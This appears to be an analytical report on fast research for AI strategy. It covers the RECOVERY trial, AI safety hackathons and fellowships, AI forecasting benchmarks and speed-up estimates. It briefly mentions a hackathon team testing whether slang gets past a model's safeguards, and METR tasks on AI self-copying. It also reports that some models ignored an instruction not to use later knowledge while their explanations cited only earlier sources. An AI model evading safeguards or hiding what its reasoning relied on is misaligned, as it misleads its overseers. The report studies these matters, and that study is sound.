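Reviews can only collect evidence that already exists. In March 2020 there was almost none on how to treat COVID-19, and hospitals had little capacity for research. The British RECOVERY trial began that month. According to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, its design drew heavily on ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart-attack treatments that busy hospitals could run because enrolling a patient took so little work. RECOVERY worked like this:

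1. A doctor judged that a patient was suitable and filled in a short online form.
2. The system randomly assigned the patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs.
3. Staff completed one more short form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days if that came sooner.
4. Researchers filled the gaps using records that the National Health Service already kept.
5. An independent committee reviewed the interim results, so that strong evidence about deaths could reach the public early.

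Hospitals enrolled more than 400 patients a day at the peak in April, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. Between 19 March and 8 June, the researchers assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a common steroid, and 4,321 to usual care alone. They announced the result in mid-June, about three months after the first patient joined.

*Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that 22.9% of patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the others, or one death avoided for about every 36 people treated. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, or one death avoided for every eight people treated. Patients who didn't need oxygen gained nothing (17.8% died with the drug and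 14% without it). A quick trial that reported only the average would have encouraged doctors to give the drug to people it didn't help.

The trial had no placebo, and doctors knew who was getting the drug. This could have distorted judgments about whether patients seemed better, but it was much less likely to distort a count of deaths.

RECOVERY could also have been faster without being less accurate. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, note that RECOVERY's 176 hospitals recruited only about 15% of eligible patients, and they consider paying for two research nurses in each hospital to raise this to 50%. At 50%, if eligible patients had arrived at a steady rate, the trial would have enrolled the same number in about 24 days instead of 81. Follow-up would still have taken 28 days.

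### Hydroxychloroquine and the trials that were too small

In the same month that RECOVERY began, Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the virus faster. They compared 20 treated patients with 16 others, without assigning them at random. They left out six more treated patients whose treatment had stopped early, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. They measured whether swabs still contained the virus on the sixth day, not whether patients survived.

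American regulators authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use on 28 March and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. By then the RECOVERY trial had also tested the drug and found no visible benefit. About 27% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% on usual care. The researchers announced this 11 days before the dexamethasone result, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*.

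The mistaken official use of hydroxychloroquine in the United States therefore lasted about 11 weeks. The error also used up research capacity, because patients and staff in each additional hydroxychloroquine trial were harder to recruit for other studies. Any harm to patients is harder to count, because many people took the drug outside trials.

RECOVERY saved time by cutting paperwork but kept random assignment, a large sample and an outcome that mattered to patients, whereas the Marseille team did without all three. The Marseille team also reported a benefit that didn't exist, a mistake that shortcuts in a literature review seldom cause.

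Other trials assigned patients at random but enrolled too few of them. Researchers had registered more than 2,500 COVID-19 trials worldwide by August 2020 (Paprica, Sydes and colleagues, 2020, *Prospective data linkage to facilitate COVID-19 trials*). Many had strict entry rules, long forms and outcomes such as time to improvement, according to *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century*, a joint opinion from four heart associations. They were too small to give clear evidence on what matters most to patients, and treatments that showed benefits in many small trials did not reduce deaths in the large ones.

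A small trial will usually miss a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25.7% to 22.9%, a trial needs about 3,700 patients in each group. Twenty-five separate trials of 300 patients would enroll about as many people, but each would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the effect, so on average 23 of them would report no significant difference. Pooling their data would recover much of the lost statistical power if the trials had all measured deaths in the same way.

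This helps explain why six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths. One of them, CoDEX in Brazil, had 299 patients in intensive care, according to *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19*. Even if dexamethasone helped these patients as much as it helped RECOVERY's ventilated patients, CoDEX had only about a 60% chance of detecting the benefit. A trial's small size doesn't necessarily reflect bad planning, because researchers stopped studying steroids once RECOVERY had reported.

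### Which conditions carry over to AI strategy

The RECOVERY trial lost little accuracy by moving fast because it had one clear outcome, enough patients, and hospitals and records already in place. Its researchers also registered the trial and published their protocol and analysis plan, according to *Clinical trial results in context*. Research on AI strategy can meet some of these conditions much more easily than others.

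Even in fast research, analysts can register their full plan in advance. An analyst with three weeks to compare two audit rules can spend the first hour writing down the question, the sources to search and the finding that would favour each rule. This is most useful when the evidence is thin, because the analyst then has the most freedom to interpret it.

Infrastructure carries over too, but somebody has to pay for it between uses. The health service would have kept its records even without RECOVERY, but a standing panel of forecasters, or an agreement that lets outside researchers into an AI company at a week's notice, exists only if a funder or government wants one before having a particular question to answer. METR could study Anthropic in 11 weeks because it had access. A team that spends six months negotiating for access loses most of the benefit of a quick study.

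Researchers can get an adequate sample when the question is about many people or products, as in trials of how much AI helps programmers or a survey of benefit agencies, but not for many of the largest questions. There are only a few frontier AI companies and one European Union, and nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. Researchers can add cases from other industries, such as nuclear power or aviation, but these cases are less like AI.

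The hardest condition to meet is a clear outcome. RECOVERY's researchers could count deaths after 28 days. Someone who asks whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe has no similar count and will be tempted to use a substitute, such as how many companies have signed a safety commitment. The COVID-19 trials illustrate the danger, since a treatment can improve the substitute without saving anyone. Some strategic questions contain a part with a measurable answer, and a quick study should concentrate on those parts. For example, researchers can look at how companies responded to reporting laws in other industries to estimate whether AI companies would report serious incidents if the law required it.

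Literature reviews on AI strategy will also look more like the cash-transfer review than the lymphoma one, because so much of the evidence is in company documents, think-tank reports and blog posts. One cheap precaution is to have two people search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 relevant reports, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 60% of the first person's reports. If their 18 are also 60% of everything relevant, the total is:

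20 × 18 / 12 = 30

Together they have 26 reports, so about four are missing. Marshall and colleagues used this method, called capture-recapture, to check their own matching of studies to PubMed. It works only if the two searches are independent. Two analysts who read the same blogs will find many of the same reports and underestimate how many they have missed.

Even with these precautions, fast answers about AI strategy may be wrong more than 10% of the time. The medical figures exist because researchers could compare rapid reviews with careful ones on thousands of topics, and AI strategy has no comparable set of reviews. A funder could start a small one by giving the same ten questions to one team for a month and to another for a year. Comparing their answers would show how often more time changes the result. For questions about events within the next few years, it would eventually also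 show which team was right.

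## What do research sprints, hackathons and short fellowships produce?

Some AI safety organisations run research sprints, which are events of days or weeks with a fixed end and a required output. A hackathon is a sprint that usually lasts a weekend. Apart Research, a mostly online organisation with about four full-time staff, runs hackathons and invites the best participants into longer programmes. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, held a policy-writing competition in spring 2026. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors for 12 weeks.

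| Format | Length | Cost | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart hackathon | 48 hours | About $12,500 for 300 or more people | Short research report |
| Swift Centre competition | About 5 weeks | Not given | Policy brief |
| Apart Studio | 4–6 weeks | About $1,000 per person | Research proposal |
| Apart Fellowship | 4–6 months | About $5,000 per person | Conference paper |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $27,000 per person for stipend and computing, plus housing, meals and travel | Research with a mentor |

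These programmes can train people, produce papers, or provide findings that change a decision-maker's choice. A programme may train people well without ever changing a decision, so a funder needs separate evidence for each benefit.

### From a weekend to a paper

At an Apart hackathon, teams have 48 hours to turn an idea into a short report, which judges then score. Apart invites teams with promising reports into its Studio, where they develop their idea into a research proposal. Teams with the best proposals enter the fellowship, where they carry out the full study and write it up for a conference. Apart drops many teams along the way and considers this a strength, because its staff can then focus on the most promising ones.

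*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 event on manipulation by AI, at which more than 500 participants submitted 70 projects. The organisers invited the top teams to present posters at a workshop in Paris on 26 February, less than seven weeks later. Peer-reviewed papers usually take longer, but they have to meet a much higher standard than workshop posters. A summer programme run by EleutherAI, an open research group, led to at least four workshop papers, though some participants kept working for months after it ended.

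Open events also have to avoid some subjects. For a biosecurity hackathon in April 2026, the organisers planned to check every report for dangerous information before releasing it, and they rejected topics that involved directly stress-testing biosafety measures. A government might badly want to know how those measures fail, but it would need a small group of vetted people to test them.

### Twenty-two papers and 485 reports

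Apart Research reports that by November 2025 more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 hackathons and submitted 485 reports. Apart had also supported 105 fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed publications, and it counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations.

Dividing 22 publications by 485 reports gives 4.5%, but this is not the chance that a report becomes a paper. Apart Research credits the publications to its fellows and doesn't say that each one began as a hackathon report. One report could also lead to two papers, and a team that submitted its report in October 2025 had too little time to get through peer review by November. In early 2026, Apart reported a total of 55 events and still 22 papers. The ratio had therefore probably fallen, without any change in the quality of the earlier reports.

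The number of papers also depends on how many teams Apart can support. If twice as many teams wrote excellent reports next year, four staff could not help twice as many publish. To measure a success rate, Apart would have to follow every report from one period for perhaps 18 months and count how many led to a paper.

Dividing 22 papers by 105 fellows is also misleading, because fellows work in teams. If each paper had three fellows as authors and no fellow wrote more than one, 66 of the 105 (63%) would have published.

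Apart counts about ten participants for every report, but teams at the Mexican hackathon described below had three or four members. If that team size is typical, about two-thirds of participants never submitted anything. Now that a language model can draft much of a report, the number of reports is also a poor measure of how much people learned.

A funder interested mainly in trained people can use Apart's prices to estimate roughly what each placement costs. At about $12,500 per hackathon, $1,000 for each of the 45 people who have been through the Studio and $5,000 per fellow, all this activity would cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. If half of the 30 people placed would have found similar jobs anyway, the cost per additional person doubles to about $75,000. The estimate leaves out donated computing and volunteers' time, but it probably overstates what the earlier, smaller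 events cost. Apart says it kept few records of people at local sites, so it may have missed some placements.

### A weekend in Bogotá and Mexico

In June 2026 Apart and local groups held a hackathon across 17 cities in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. The Bogotá organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, started preparing six weeks ahead. The Bogotá event had 179 applicants, and 33 people came on the Friday. On Sunday, a national election day, 24 were still working, and 12 stayed until 5 a.m. to finish. Twenty-five of the 33 people, working in 11 teams, submitted reports.

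The Bogotá event cost about $3,430, or $104 per person and $310 per report. That excludes the organiser's unpaid evenings and weekends, and the judging, prizes and website, which Apart paid for centrally. AI Safety México spent only about $35 per person on its events in Mérida and Guadalajara, because universities and the government lent the venues. Those events had 65 participants, and another 42 people organised, spoke, judged, mentored or volunteered. If each of the 42 gave ten hours, that would be more than six hours of unpaid help per participant.

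Of the 106 people who registered in Mexico, 61% attended, and they submitted 19 projects. None had published AI safety research. Many arrived expecting to build a product, as they would at an industry hackathon. The organisers discovered this during a three-hour practice session on the first day, in time for mentors to steer the teams towards research questions. One team tested whether Mexican slang gets past a model's safeguards. Daniel Hernández, a mentor in Guadalajara, said that by the final presentations participants could point to where their solutions failed, a skill researchers need.

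The Mexican projects ranked below average among all entries from the 17 cities. One was in the top 20% and four were in the top half, whereas a typical group of that size would have had about four in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half. AI Safety México calls the rankings notable for such inexperienced teams. In Bogotá, where most people were also new to the field, three of the 11 projects were in the top 5%. With so few teams, one or two strong groups could explain the difference.

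Apart has since accepted one Mexican project, on regulating AI in a middle power, into its fellowship. AI Safety México says research centres and the Jalisco state government have also engaged with the hackathon's work, but it doesn't describe any decision that followed.

### Who used the results?

A hackathon is more likely to produce something useful if somebody has already said what they need. In March 2024 METR needed tasks for testing whether AI systems could copy themselves or do research without human help. Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* set out what METR would pay for:

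1. A good idea for a task earned $20. One example was to monitor the website of a company that sells AI chips, and send an alert when they came into stock.
2. A good specification, which took two to six hours to write, earned $200. It had to include the instructions and a description of everything the test-taker could use.
3. A working version earned about three times what a professional would be paid for doing the task, plus a bonus. A ten-hour task could bring in up to $4,500.

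Before submitting a working version, the team had to get a person to complete the whole task using exactly the materials an AI agent would get, and then test a simple AI agent on it. These checks catch impossible or confusing tasks, which would make an AI system look less capable than it is.

Apart Research later said it had helped METR outsource the creation of hundreds of tasks and find people to hire. Sami Jawhar, for example, joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. METR wanted to use the tasks, but Apart doesn't say how many METR kept or whether results from any of them changed what an AI company did.

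Another named user is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which held a hackathon with Apart. The results contributed to a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Apart says DarkBench, its test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, led the EU AI Office to invite Esben Kran, Apart's former chief executive, to give technical assistance on testing for manipulation. Apart also gave the team at Meta a critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests, but doesn't claim that Meta changed them.

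In a 2025 fundraising answer, Apart Research lists dozens of organisations whose researchers have cited its work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK Health Security Agency. A citation shows that someone there knew of the work. A funder looking for evidence of uptake would want a specific decision and some reason to think it would have gone differently without the work. METR's decision to hire Jawhar comes closest, but the benefit there came from finding a talented person rather than from answering a research question.

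### Twenty-nine briefs for ministers

The Swift Centre tried to make entries more useful for decisions by asking entrants to write for the people who make them. Entrants were due to receive five forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, at the start of March 2026. The Swift Centre said at the launch that the forecasts covered how independently AI systems would act, job changes in British finance and IT, a possible AI market crash, G20 decisions on weapons that operate without human control, and biological threats aided by language models. All five concerned events in the following 18 to 24 months.

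Entrants chose one forecast and had until 6 April to write advice for the relevant minister. They had to explain the issue, set out up to three options with their costs and risks, and recommend one. The template was four pages long. The organiser, who had written such advice in Britain, argued that a policy official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. He thought most AI policy work draws attention to a problem but leaves officials to work out what to do about it.

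The competition attracted 29 entries, and the Swift Centre published them all. The judges came from Britain and the United States and had backgrounds in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy. The Centre singled out entries that included advice on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips and on British rules for autonomous weapons. It planned to work with the highest-rated entrants to get their briefs to decision-makers, but when it announced the results, it named no official who had read or used one.

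The format makes entrants say who should act and how, but it doesn't require them to find a decision that the minister is about to make. Even an excellent brief may therefore arrive when nobody can use it. Entrants also don't have to show that their advice depends on the forecast. Someone who gives a market crash a 20% chance and recommends that regulators test whether banks could survive it might well give the same advice at 5% or 50%.

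### Does training pay off in time?

The evidence on training is better, though most of it comes from the programmes themselves. MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Such figures can depend heavily on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which reports an earlier survey, found that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control, but only 46% of alumni had responded. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did.

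Even an accurate figure wouldn't show what effect MATS had. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, and many people strong enough to be selected from so many applicants would have entered the field anyway. MATS mentors already rank their applicants, so it could estimate its effect with little extra work by comparing people who just received an offer with those who just missed one.

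How a programme helps its alumni also matters. In a 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger CV may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job. Some alumni also take jobs that a funder worried about AI risk might not want to pay for. MATS found that two alumni were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, though one of them also worked on alignment.

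Fellows often publish papers well after their fellowship ends. Of the respondents to the 2025 survey, 17 of the 20 from the oldest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 12 of the 33 from the newest. Fellows seem to find work sooner. MATS followed up the 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

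Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues do, may still think this is too slow. Suppose a software engineer with no background in AI safety joins a 12-week programme in January 2027, then takes five months to find a job and starts around the beginning of September. If only work done by the end of 2027 mattered, she would have four useful months, and a funder would do better to hire people who already have the skills. The Multiplier post on master's degrees gives much more weight to early work, but even with its weights she would still have about 72 of the 87 points before 2037 ahead of her.

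The engineer gives up no safety work while she trains, because she wasn't doing any. The main loss is her mentor's time, which is 36 hours, or about one working week, if the mentor spends three hours a week with her. If 61% of fellows go into full-time safety work, and a third of those wouldn't have done so without the programme, each fellow adds an average of about three and a half weeks of work by the end of 2027. That makes up for the mentor's time by then if an hour of a newcomer's work is worth a little more than a quarter as much as an hour of the mentor's. It might not make up for the $27,000, or the programme staff's time, until well into 2028.

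A newcomer who went through Apart's hackathon, Studio and fellowship without a break would need five to eight months before starting to look for a job, compared with 12 weeks at MATS. But a hackathon can also redirect people who need little training. Apart estimated in a 2025 fundraising answer that 30–40% of its participants are mid-career technical professionals. An experienced security engineer who spends a weekend on a METR task can deliver something usable by Monday, even if she never changes jobs.

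## How far do current language models speed up forecasting and strategy research?

Language models can also shorten a study. A strategy project usually involves choosing the question, searching for evidence, forecasting, analyzing, checking and writing. Researchers know most about how well models forecast, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Evidence on how well they do the other parts is patchy.

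### Forecasting against the best people

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI describes its two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and software generates "dataset" questions from databases, for example of share prices. Forecasters receive a Brier score, which is the average squared distance between their probabilities and what happened:

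Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The institute also adjusts the scores for difficulty, because forecasters don't all answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they had probably done so by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of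 several models. A test of whether superforecasters were still more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data fit parity well but don't prove it. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with the newest systems. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters are given the current market price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten that price, and that 442 had scored worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Someone who copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the best forecasters. A foundation choosing between two programmes usually has no market price to copy, so these scores may exaggerate how much a model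 would help it.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
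| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the professionals gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred and the bots gave it 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

The summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but Metaculus had counted nine in the spring. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a funder who wants to combine AI forecasts should choose a few good systems.

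On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that cup. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck greatly affects the result. The team scores are better evidence that bots and professionals are now close in skill.

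### When the answer leaks

Researchers using ForecastBench and Metaculus have to wait for events to happen before they can score forecasts. Backtesting, in which researchers ask a model to forecast events that are already over, is quicker. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, casts doubt on several claims of superhuman forecasting because they rely on backtesting. The model's training data may include the outcome, and a web search limited to earlier dates can return misdated pages that mention what happened later.

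Even a small leak of outcomes can make a model appear much more accurate. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.101 without leaks. If the outcomes of one question in five leak and the model scores a perfect zero on those, its average falls to 0.8 × 0.101, or about 0.081, the same as the superforecasters' score.

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked models to forecast the US interest rate a year ahead, using economic statistics from a past date, such as May 2005, and no other knowledge from after May 2002. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and 2002 limit, but changed the stated date to one long after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would give the same spread of forecasts both times, because it would be using the same information, but none of the models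 they tested did.

In one example, the model Kimi K2 correctly forecast a rate of 5% for May 2006. One correct answer could be luck. If the model instead used information from after the 2002 limit, a reader could not have told from its explanation, which cited only earlier experience.

Researchers can also give a model an unfair advantage after it has made its forecasts. In one backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, where lower scores are better, a model scored 0.0999 and the human crowd scored 0.0952. The model moved ahead, with a score of 0.0934, only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the result also did not replicate on a different set of questions.

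### The forecasts that strategy needs

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China are to sign a treaty that slows AI development, with checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Even if these figures are right, a funder deciding whether to pay for a campaign for the treaty also needs to know how much the campaign would raise the chance. A $10 million campaign might be an excellent purchase if it raised the chance from 1% to 2%, but would be a waste of money if it had no effect.

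The funder needs two conditional forecasts, the chance of a treaty with the campaign and the chance without it. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

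Even a good conditional forecast has the same problem as the crux questions, since the condition may predict the outcome without causing it. Forecasting the outcome under many combinations of background conditions, then changing only the condition that the funder controls, might help. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. At the $8 that Astral Codex Ten paid for one AI forecast, covering them all would cost about $8,200. At least one company already does something similar, but no one has studied how well it works. The institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect directly.

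AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, as superforecasters have, perhaps because both start from historical rates of change. Some experts reply that these misses should count as roughly one, since AI abilities tend to improve together. Asking a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't help much. According to the institute's experts, it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow. A funder planning for short timelines should therefore trust an AI system's forecast about AI policy less than its forecast about an election.

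### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

People usually write forecasting questions by hand, as the Forecasting Research Institute's staff did for its crux questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models do it instead. They work at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. Their system worked in five steps, over six days in autumn 2025:

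1. The researchers collected 2,500 texts as starting points. Of these, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies.
2. AI agents read each text, searched the web and drafted up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073.
3. Other agents gave each question exact rules for deciding the answer.
4. Three more agents rated whether the question would reward skill, whether it was unambiguous and whether software could find the answer afterwards. A question needed the top rating from all three.
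5. The system removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, or about 11% of the drafts.

The web searches in the second step were important because, in earlier trials without them, models invented sources for settling the answers and wrote questions about events that organisers had already postponed.

When the questions came due, an expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 and found that three had no valid answer under their own rules. One of these failed because a government shutdown stopped the data collection, which the question writer could hardly have foreseen. The researchers estimate that 3.9% of all the questions have this problem, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because their method adds one imaginary bad question and one imaginary good one to the sample, giving 4/102. Metaculus has cancelled about 8% of its questions, so the automated system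 may be better, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

Other forecasters judged 149 of the questions in advance and were less impressed. They accepted about three-quarters, rejecting 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The questions separate better forecasters from worse ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. Because 29% of the events happened, someone who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. On a sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it received research and forecasts on three to five smaller questions before answering, although this difference could be due to chance.

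Bosse and colleagues mainly wanted questions that test forecasting skill and treated usefulness for a decision as secondary, which limits how much their work helps a strategy project. One question was whether any Atlético Madrid player would be among the Spanish league's three top scorers at the end of December. It has a clear answer, but not one that would help a ministry make a decision. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. This is a developer's description, and it doesn't show whether the questions are worth asking. An analyst could still use such a system to draft several hundred questions in a day, then work with the decision-maker to discard those whose answers wouldn't affect the decision.

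### Searching and checking

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, which is 80 times as fast if a week is 40 hours. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. The forecaster also finds that agents can't open some web pages, are sometimes too confident and miss connections that people would make.

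His estimate covers only speed and doesn't measure how much relevant evidence the agent misses. Bosse and colleagues report that most agents struggle to use databases that require a search form and to find exact figures in long PDF files. Official registers and company filings are often published in these ways, so an analyst should search them by hand.

The same experiment also provides a rare measurement of how accurately language models check facts. Three copies of a Gemini agent looked up the answer to each of the 1,499 questions, and a different model settled their disagreements. Four of the 100 answers that the expert checked were wrong, giving an estimated error rate of 4.9%. This is below the 10% that the median guideline developer or policymaker would accept from a rapid review, though looking up whether an event happened is easier than weighing conflicting studies.

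Some errors are predictable, such as missing events that don't make the news. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because such additions aren't always reported. Three agents that make the same mistake will agree with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence on obscure questions.

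The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. Checking all 1,499 questions at that speed would take about 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, whereas the sample of 100 took about 22 hours. An analyst can likewise check a random sample of an agent's claims, along with every claim the recommendation depends on.

### Agents that do the whole study

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In two case studies, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original work rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case study with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

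Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and authors may judge an answer harshly when it differs from their own. But the agents finished the engineering in both cases, so faster coding alone would not have produced an acceptable result.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on strategy or policy analysis. A foundation that commissions forty similar grant assessments a year could run one cheaply. It would randomly choose which analysts may use a model, record their hours, and ask a programme officer to grade all forty reports without knowing which analysts were allowed to use one. Until then, evidence on analysis and writing has to come from studies of other kinds of work. In METR's survey, for example, technical workers reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

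### Why ten weeks become 4.6

An invented foundation wants to know whether to pay for outside audits of AI companies or for legal help for whistleblowers who work there. One analyst could answer the question in ten weeks. With a generous assumption about what a model can take over, and a tenfold speed-up on that share, the project looks like this:

| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks the model takes over | Weeks with AI |
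|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question with the director | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Searching | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Forecasting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Analysis | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Checking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **4.6** |

The model makes 60% of the work ten times as fast, but the whole project only about 2.2 times as fast. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. If f is the share of the work that speeds up and s is the factor by which it does, then:

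Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s] = 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

The hope that AI will make forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster has probably already come true for single forecasts. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 and waited five minutes for an AI forecast of whether the rate of common colds in the United States will halve by 2040. It estimates that human forecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks. If they took two 40-hour weeks and charged $20,000, the AI system would be 960 times as fast and cost 1/2,500 as much. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the 15 most successful bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost even less, about $1.40 per question.

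The effect on the foundation's project is much smaller. If forecasting became 100 times as fast and nothing else changed, the project would still take about 8.5 weeks. If all of the model's work became 100 times as fast, it would take just under 4.1 weeks. Even an instant model would leave four weeks of human work, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

After the first tenfold gain, the analyst can therefore save more time by shortening the human steps. Cutting a week from checking would save more than making the model instant. But less checking would be risky, because a model that finds 200 sources in an afternoon gives the analyst more to check. If checking took one week longer, the project would take 5.6 weeks and the speed-up would fall to 1.8 times.

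A speed-up of 2.2 times can still determine whether an answer arrives in time to be useful. In an earlier example, a legislature was due to vote in four weeks on two kinds of audit, and comparing them would have taken six weeks. At 2.2 times the speed, the comparison would take less than three weeks.

### Should technical studies wait for better tools?

If tools keep improving, some studies may not be worth starting yet. For example, a study might need 12 weeks of coding and 4 weeks of other work. If better AI halves the coding time every year, the study would take 16 weeks if started now but only 10 if started in a year. Since most researchers have more ideas than time, they could postpone the projects that need the most engineering and do others first.

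The advice to wait is good for a study that nobody needs by a particular date, such as a large collection of test problems meant for use over many years, but bad when someone will make the decision before the results arrive. The team that starts now finishes in week 16 and the team that waits finishes in week 62, so a regulator who must choose between two monitoring rules in week 30 can use only the first team's answer.

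Waiting for better tools saves labour, but it doesn't produce the answer sooner. A team that starts right away and adopts better tools as they appear will finish no later than a team that waits.

The funder with $100 million to spend over two years would spend about $44 million in the 46 weeks between the two finishing dates. If it has the 80% accurate study and a 30% chance of acting on it, guidance on that money is worth about 6 units of benefit. Six weeks of a researcher's time at $3,000 a week costs $18,000, which would produce about 0.03 units through the funder's usual programme. Even if the researcher's time were worth a hundred times what it costs, the funder would do better not to wait.

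A team can also do the work in two stages. It can start now by agreeing on the question with the decision-maker, negotiating access to a company's data and trying a small version by hand, since better coding tools will do little to shorten these tasks. If the small version shows that both options are about equally good, or that the decision has moved to the following year, the team can postpone the expensive engineering.

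Some evidence will become unavailable if researchers wait. A team that had put off METR's first trial until coding was cheaper would now find it very hard to recruit a comparison group, because many developers refuse to work without AI.

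## Do governments act on forecasts and research findings?

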